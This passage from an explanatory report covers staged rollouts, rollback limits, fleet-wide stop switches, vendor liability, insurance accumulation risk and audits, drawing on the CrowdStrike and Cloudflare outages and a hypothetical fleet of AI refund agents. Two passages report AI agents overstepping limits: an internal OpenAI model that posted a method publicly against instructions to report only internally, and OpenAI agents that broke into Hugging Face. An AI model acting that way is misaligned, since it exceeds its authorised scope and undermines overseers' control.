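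Failing stale doesn't help with a setting that is readable but wrong, such as a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500. Old data can also become dangerous, so the operator has to decide how long each item remains usable. The retailer with a thousand refund agents might choose these rules:

| What the agents can't read | How long they may use the old copy | What they do after that |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | A month | Answer without them and tell the customer |
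| Refund limits | A week | Draft refunds for a clerk to approve |
| List of recalled products | One hour | Stop recommending products |
| Permission from the stop switch | One minute | Stop making payments |

A program that keeps running with reduced function also needs a safe default value. In November 2025, a default bot score of zero led some Cloudflare customers to block real visitors.

### Getting in during an outage

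Engineers can't use a stop switch or restore an old version if the outage has locked them out. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so a network failure can also block the people trying to repair it. InfoQ (2026) reported that such circular dependencies had slowed the company's response to past outages. Cloudflare had emergency "break glass" access, but only a handful of people could use it, and it covered few of the tools they needed.

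Cloudflare identified the tools that engineers need to see what is happening, find the fault and make changes. It then built backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services. After exercises with small teams, it held a drill across the whole engineering department on 7 April 2026, with more than 200 staff. Automated checks can confirm that a backup login works, but only a drill shows whether people remember where it is and can use it under pressure. Cloudflare's account gives no recovery times from the drill, so it doesn't show whether these preparations made recovery faster. Wider emergency access gives attackers more accounts to steal.

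An AI company can have a similar circular dependency if its engineers rely on the affected model to diagnose faults and write repairs. They need either a model from elsewhere or a manual procedure that people have practised.

Cloudflare also set up a separate team to keep customers informed during an outage, with updates every 30 or 60 minutes even when there is no news. This would matter even more for AI agents, because a customer who learns at noon that its agents have been making bad changes since nine can stop building on those changes.

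### What a rollback leaves behind

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which an operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the outside world, some of which nobody can reverse. Restoring the August version of the refund agents fixes future refunds but does not correct the 5,420 already made.

| What the bad version did | Possible repair | What may remain |
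|---|---|---|
| Sent a message | Send a correction | The recipient has read it and perhaps acted on it |
| Made a payment | Ask for the money back | Some people refuse or have spent it |
| Merged code into a product | Reverse the change | Newer code that depends on it, and data it has altered |
| Saved a memory | Delete entries from that version | Decisions and newer memories based on those entries |
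| Prompted another agent to act | Warn that agent's operator | Changes in systems that the first operator doesn't control |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case of other people and agents reacting to a model's action. An internal model found a way to train a small language model in fewer steps and posted it to a public code site, despite instructions to report only within the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contest participants had already seen the method, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which was working for another company. The leak did little harm because the idea was useful and the other participants gave credit, but a leaked password or customer list would have been just as impossible to take back.

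Restoring an agent can create new errors too. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save an agent's state and restore it after a failure. Some save only the conversation and the agent's progress, others save the files it is working on, and others save the entire virtual machine. None of them restores a bank's records. If the retailer returns an agent to a point just before it paid a refund, the agent has no record of the payment and may make it again. A partial restoration can also leave an agent with older files that never passed a safety check and a note saying that its files passed.

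A repair can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, let an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it afterwards, and then tried several ways of undoing the agent's change. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text but erased that person's work. Merging the two sets of changes preserved the work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but when the edits overlapped, somebody had to resolve the conflict.

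These problems are already common. In a 2026 survey of businesses cited by Wu and colleagues, 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% had lost revenue because of agents' failures. Yet *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and state, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback. Methods for undoing effects outside the agent, such as payments and deletions, were the rarest.

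### Making actions easier to undo

The operator has to know what the agents did before undoing anything. A useful action log records the agent, its version, the time, the state before the action and any earlier results that the action relied on. On 1 October, the operator could use this log to list every refund that the new version had paid since midnight. It could also find memories from the bad version and newer entries that the restored agents had derived from them.

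A *compensating action* offsets an earlier one, as a return payment offsets a refund. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that use this idea. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. The order matters because an agent that opened an account and put money in it has to take the money out before closing the account. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions taken, which a dedicated "undo agent" can reverse. Reversing thousands of tasks is harder because other agents may have acted in between. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) leaves this problem open. A mass reversal is also a new action by the whole fleet, so the operator should try it on ten refunds before reclaiming 5,420.

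With *delayed commitment*, the agent prepares an action, but a separate program holds it for a time. If the program holds every refund for 30 minutes, and halting an agent also freezes its held refunds, then no wrong refund leaves the company in the fastest case in the table of delays, where the halt takes less than 17 minutes. In the slowest case, the hold stops only about 830 of the 5,420 wrong refunds.

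*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that delays an agent's actions until it has checked the task as a whole. The agent changes files in a separate copy, and messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. This can catch a sequence of steps that each look harmless, such as reading a log that contains a password, summarising the log and posting the summary. In 45 test tasks designed to lead to a violation, agents without protection committed one every time. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 before any harm, and Cordon stopped all 45. Undoing local changes typically took about four thousandths of a second. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the tests concern breaches of a stated policy. Cordon would catch the late refunds only if its policy correctly checked the date. Once an action has left the outbox, the system can only record it or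 help to compensate for it.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services provide the delay themselves. A payment company could treat an agent's payment as tentative until a confirmation arrives, or label all the effects of one task so that it can reverse them together. This would be more thorough, but every service the agents use would have to cooperate.

Operators can't delay every action or have a person approve each one, so they need to know which actions are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools for AI agents into five classes. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated the actions of 115 (57%) as irreversible. An action counts as exactly reversible only if the operator has a complete record of the earlier state and can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The classifications are still drafts.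 When one author reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 of the others as harder to undo.

Waghmare and Sufi also applied an approval rule based on these classes to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. The rule would have required human approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, a fleet handling two million requests a day would need more than three million approvals a day. Operators of large fleets therefore have to rely mainly on short holds and automatic checks, and keep human approval for the few actions that could do the most damage.

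### Stopping and restarting the whole fleet

A halt is a change that reaches every agent at once, and it can cause an outage, as Cloudflare's killswitch did in December 2025. A halt that works correctly can also do harm. It might interrupt an agent that has cancelled a customer's old delivery but not yet booked the new one. If all 100,000 agents stop and pass their work to human staff, the staff suddenly receive 83,000 requests an hour.

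The operator can reduce this harm by stopping only what it needs to. On 1 October it could block refunds but still let the agents answer questions, finish bookings and queue refund requests. If it has to stop the agents completely, it can let each one reach a safe point first, with a time limit in case a faulty agent never gets there. Driverless cars, for example, need somewhere to go before they stop. Waymo began bringing its cars back nearly three hours before it suspended service during the San Francisco blackout.

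The operator can try even a stop order on a small canary group before sending it to the whole fleet. Trying it on 100 agents for one minute allows about 28 more wrong refunds, which is acceptable if it reveals that the order crashes the agents. The delay would not be acceptable if the agents were deleting hospital records, so the operator should also test the stop switch regularly when nothing is wrong.

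Restarting all the agents together can overload the systems they share, as happened to Google's database in June 2025. Suppose each agent reads 50 records when it starts, and the database can supply 10,000 records a second beyond its normal work. If all 100,000 agents start at once, each gets only about three records in the first 30 seconds. If the agents give up after 30 seconds and start over, none of them ever finishes starting. A wave of 5,000 agents would finish in 25 seconds, so starting a new wave every 30 seconds would get the whole fleet running in ten minutes.

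Operators can also test the rollback on the first wave before applying it more widely. CISA, the FBI and the ACSC recommend checking that a rollback has worked and guarding against data loss. For the refund agents, this means checking a few late requests on the restored version, comparing unfinished refunds with the bank's records so that nobody is paid twice, and setting aside memories from the bad version.

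If the fault could recur, the operator may need to approve each kind of work separately before it resumes. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. A month later, many jobs using its upcoming Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

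## Rules, contracts and audits on software updates

A hospital that runs CrowdStrike's sensor, or a retailer that rents AI agents from a vendor, depends on updates that another company writes and releases. These customers usually can't watch the rollout, so they must rely on official rules, their contracts and whatever evidence the vendor will show them. Regulators, auditors and insurers are in much the same position.

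### The October 2024 government guide

Three months after the outage, CISA, the FBI and the ACSC published *Safe Software Deployment*, a guide for companies that release software to customers. It divides a release into six phases:

1. **Planning.** The company decides what a successful release would look like and holds a "pre-mortem", in which staff try to predict how it could fail.
2. **Development and testing.** Engineers test in conditions close to those of real customers, and sometimes try to make the deployment process itself fail.
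3. **Internal rollout.** The company's own staff use the new version first.
4. **Canary testing.** A small number of customers or systems receive it.
5. **Controlled rollout.** More of them receive it in steps, and the company may need an emergency stop.
6. **Feedback.** Staff use the results, including near misses, to plan the next release.

The agencies want every code and configuration change to go through these phases. Before the outage, CrowdStrike released sensor code in stages, but not content updates.

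The agencies encourage companies to follow the guide but set no penalty for ignoring it. They also give no minimum canary size or waiting time, and they let each company decide how much faster to send an urgent security fix. A vendor that tried an update on ten customers for one minute could claim to have followed all six phases. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Google contributed to the guide, which probably made it more realistic but less demanding.

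The guidance is still useful to outsiders because a vendor that follows it will have documents to show them. The agencies want senior business leaders to approve the emergency instructions at least once a year, and staff to practise regularly with simulated incidents. They also recommend letting customers control when they receive updates, and having a plan for informing them before, during and after a release.

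### Microsoft's conditions for security companies

Microsoft has more leverage than the agencies because security companies need its cooperation to make their products work well with Windows. In June 2025 it announced new conditions for members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for makers of security products. Members have to release product updates gradually through deployment rings, monitor the updates for harm and test how they respond to incidents.

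Microsoft also announced plans for a private preview in July 2025 of a way for security products to run outside the Windows kernel. If a product running this way made the same error as CrowdStrike's driver, Windows could close it and keep the computer running. This would have prevented most of the damage in July 2024, but it doesn't replace a staged rollout. A bad update could still switch off protection on every machine at once, or make the product block a program that a hospital needs.

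### What customers can recover

Delta's contract with CrowdStrike capped each company's liability at twice the cost of the subscription and excluded indirect losses such as lost revenue. The limits did not apply to gross negligence, which under Georgia law means roughly a failure to take even slight care. Delta therefore has to prove much more than an ordinary mistake to recover most of its losses.

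Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, accusing it of releasing the update with hardly any testing, "without staged deployments" and without Delta's consent, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled in May 2025 that Delta could try to prove gross negligence. She noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the fault. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true, not whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

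The judge also let Delta's claim of computer trespass proceed. CrowdStrike argues that the contract authorised it to update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*. If Delta wins on this point, vendors will have to check more carefully whether a customer's general permission covers every kind of update.

Other parts of the ruling favoured CrowdStrike. Under the *economic loss rule*, a company generally can't avoid the limits in a contract by suing for negligence or another civil wrong instead. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that Ellerbe applied the rule because two sophisticated businesses could have agreed otherwise. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be in the single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2% of the roughly $500 million Delta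 lost.

CrowdStrike reported in its accounts for the quarter ending 30 April 2026 that the case was still in discovery, when each side obtains evidence from the other. No court had yet decided whether releasing the update to everyone at once was grossly negligent.

Passengers have done worse than Delta. A federal court in Texas dismissed their class action in June 2025, ruling that a federal airline deregulation law overrides such claims (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, 2025). The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal in May without giving reasons. The passengers then asked all the court's judges to review the decision (Chiem, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, 2026). Neither ruling dealt with how CrowdStrike released the update.

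The outage has cost CrowdStrike little compared with the damage it caused. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* and its later accounts show about $196 million in expenses from the incident up to April 2026, after insurance. That is less than 4% of the $5.4 billion in losses that Parametrix estimated for large American companies alone. CrowdStrike's share price fell by almost a third in 11 days but later recovered much of the loss.

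CrowdStrike's standard warranty, described in the same accounts, may matter more in future cases. It promises that the company's services will perform consistently with "general industry standards that are reasonably applicable". A customer harmed by an unstaged update today could cite the 2024 guide as evidence of those standards. CrowdStrike could reply that the guide is only advice, but it would have to explain why it helped write the guide.

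### What a vendor's public statements prove

Shareholders also sued CrowdStrike, claiming that it had misled them about its testing. In *In re CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), the US District Court for the Western District of Texas examined 15 of the company's statements. One, from a 2021 blog post by an engineer, was "we always do canary deployments of new services".

The court found that this sentence would not have misled a reasonable investor about Rapid Response Content. It appeared in a technical post about data formats and referred to new services. CrowdStrike's annual reports promoted automatic, real-time protection for every customer, and the court thought investors would more plausibly conclude from this that the content did not go through normal testing and rollout. Customers can likewise infer that a vendor promising instant protection for everyone may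 not be staging the updates that deliver it.

Two statements about federal security requirements were more of a problem for CrowdStrike. The shareholders said these requirements included testing before release and phased rollouts. But three of the four controls they cited, including those on testing software before use, did not apply at CrowdStrike's "Moderate" authorisation level. The court still found it plausible that investors would think CrowdStrike met the stricter requirements, because the company had not made its level clear. Customers should therefore check what a certificate's level covers, since even a genuine certificate may not require the test they care about.

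The shareholders' case failed because they had not adequately alleged that executives intended to mislead them or were severely reckless, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026). The shareholders did not appeal. The court's comments concern what investors would have understood, so they don't settle whether CrowdStrike took enough care of its customers.

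### What binds providers of AI models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Its code of practice is a voluntary document that providers can sign to help show that they comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. None of the three gives a business that runs AI agents much protection against an unexpected update:

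| What a customer might want | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's law | Providers' own promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a change | Providers must keep their documentation up to date, but have no duty to warn customers in advance | Developers must publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model | OpenAI promised in 2025 to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models |
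| A pinned version | No duty | No duty | OpenAI and Anthropic have offered developers dated versions |
| Notice before a model retires | No duty | No duty | Anthropic's documentation has promised developers at least 60 days for public models |
| Staged releases | No duty; the code lists gradually wider access as one possible safeguard | No duty | Anthropic promised in 2026 to release Claude Code changes gradually if they might make the agent less capable |

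The safety provisions in these rules mainly cover catastrophic harm, such as help with making weapons or the loss of human control over a model. An update that triples the retailer's wrong refunds is not that kind of risk. The rules also focus on the model, but the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 were all in the surrounding product. A model with a lower default reasoning effort would probably not count as substantially modified.

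The Act has stricter rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A substantial modification to one of those systems requires a new assessment of whether it meets the Act's requirements. This rule would not normally help the retailer, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include answering customers or paying refunds.

Providers' promises are useful, but a customer may find them hard to enforce unless they are in its contract. The promised notice may also be too short for a small operator. The retailer's 10 canary agents would need about 11 weeks to confirm a tripling of wrong refunds, but sixty days' notice is less than nine weeks, so the provider could retire the old model before the trial ended.

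A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for better terms. The retailer might ask the provider to keep each model version available for six months after its replacement appears, and to give 30 days' notice of changes to default settings or safety filters. The provider would reasonably want an exception for urgent safety fixes. The retailer could accept this in return for notice within an hour of any such fix, so that it can rerun its tests.

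The liability cap matters as much as the notice period. Suppose a bad model update costs a retailer $400,000 through 5,000 wrong refunds of $80 each. If the retailer pays the provider $60,000 a year and has a cap like Delta's, it can recover at most $120,000, and only if the refunds count as a direct loss.

The retailer would also have to answer to its own customers and regulators. After the July outage, the US Department of Transportation investigated how Delta had treated passengers, even though a vendor's update had started the disruption. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reported that the investigation had ended.

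### When one fault produces many insurance claims

Customers can insure against losses they can't recover from a vendor, but insurers may dispute those claims too. United Airlines says that seven insurers paid its claim for the CrowdStrike outage, while an eighth, Homesite, refused to pay a $5 million share (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026). Homesite replied that other parties had already compensated United in full (Law360, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

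Insurers worry more about *accumulation risk*, the risk that a single cause will produce claims from many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI agents and pays $1 million per claim. If each business has an independent 1% chance of a claim each year, the insurer pays about $10 million in an average year and very rarely more than twice that. But suppose 300 of the businesses use the same model, and a bad update leads 100 of them to claim. The insurer then owes $100 million at once, as much as it would normally pay in ten years.

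Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers. Much of the risk also falls under "silent coverage", older insurance policies that neither mention AI agents nor clearly exclude them. Insurers with such policies may not have charged for the risk or counted how many of their customers share a provider.

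Past claims are a poor guide to accumulation risk. An insurer could see ten years of scattered claims and have no record of a fault that affects every user of one model. Trout and colleagues add that AI agents change too quickly for insurers' usual method of starting with limited cover and expanding it as they gather data. They recommend forward-looking tests of each customer's agents to help set prices, and models of possible catastrophes.

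Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses that they can't yet insure, such as those from the failure of a model provider. This protects the insurer but leaves this retailer without cover for an event it can't control. If the provider's contract also caps its liability, the retailer bears most of the loss. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that exclusions widen the gap in cover, and they argue that insurers could offer policies worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they share data and standards. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in that market growing, but the concentration he describes is consistent with the findings of the *AI Agent Index*.

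The way an insurer counts losses can matter as much as the policy's exclusions. *Aggregation clauses* set out when several losses count as one. Suppose the retailer has to pay the first $1,000 of every claim, and its 5,000 wrong refunds were $80 each. The insurer pays nothing if each refund is a separate claim, but $399,000 if they all count as one claim because they have one cause. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies for AI agents specify what links separate losses, and a bad model update is an obvious link to include.

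Insurers can also reduce accumulation by asking how each provider releases changes. In the example of 300 businesses, a provider that stopped the bad update after it had reached a tenth of its customers would cause about 10 claims instead of 100. Counting customers per provider is not enough, because businesses that use different models may still share a tool, a safety filter or a source of instructions.

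### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor can learn more from a random sample of past changes than from a written policy. If one change in ten skips staged rollout, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of three has only a 27% chance. The auditor should draw the sample from records on the machines or agents that received the changes. In early 2024, a sample from CrowdStrike's list of sensor versions would have shown careful staging every time, but a sample of all the files arriving on a customer's computer would have been mostly content sent to everyone at once.

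| Evidence to ask for | A weak answer |
|---|---|
| A list of every route by which a change can reach the fleet, and the date of the last check | A release policy that covers only new software versions |
| For each sampled change, the time it reached each stage and the share of the fleet that had it | A diagram of the stages, or examples that the vendor chose |
| The limits that would have stopped each release, with proof that staff set them beforehand | "We monitor closely", or only uptime and customer ratings |
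| A release that the vendor stopped, and who stopped it | "We have never needed to" |
| Every change in the past year that skipped a stage, with the reason and any later tests | "Only in emergencies", without a list |
| A test or calculation of the load on shared staff and services if the whole fleet ran the new version | Good results from a small canary |
| Times from the latest drill of the stop switch and rollback, and a list of actions that nobody can undo | A written recovery plan that nobody has practised |
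| For AI agents, which parts the customer can pin, for how long, and what can still change | A model name without a version, or a pinned model with unannounced changes to prompts and filters |
| The scope and level of any certificate | A logo on the vendor's website |
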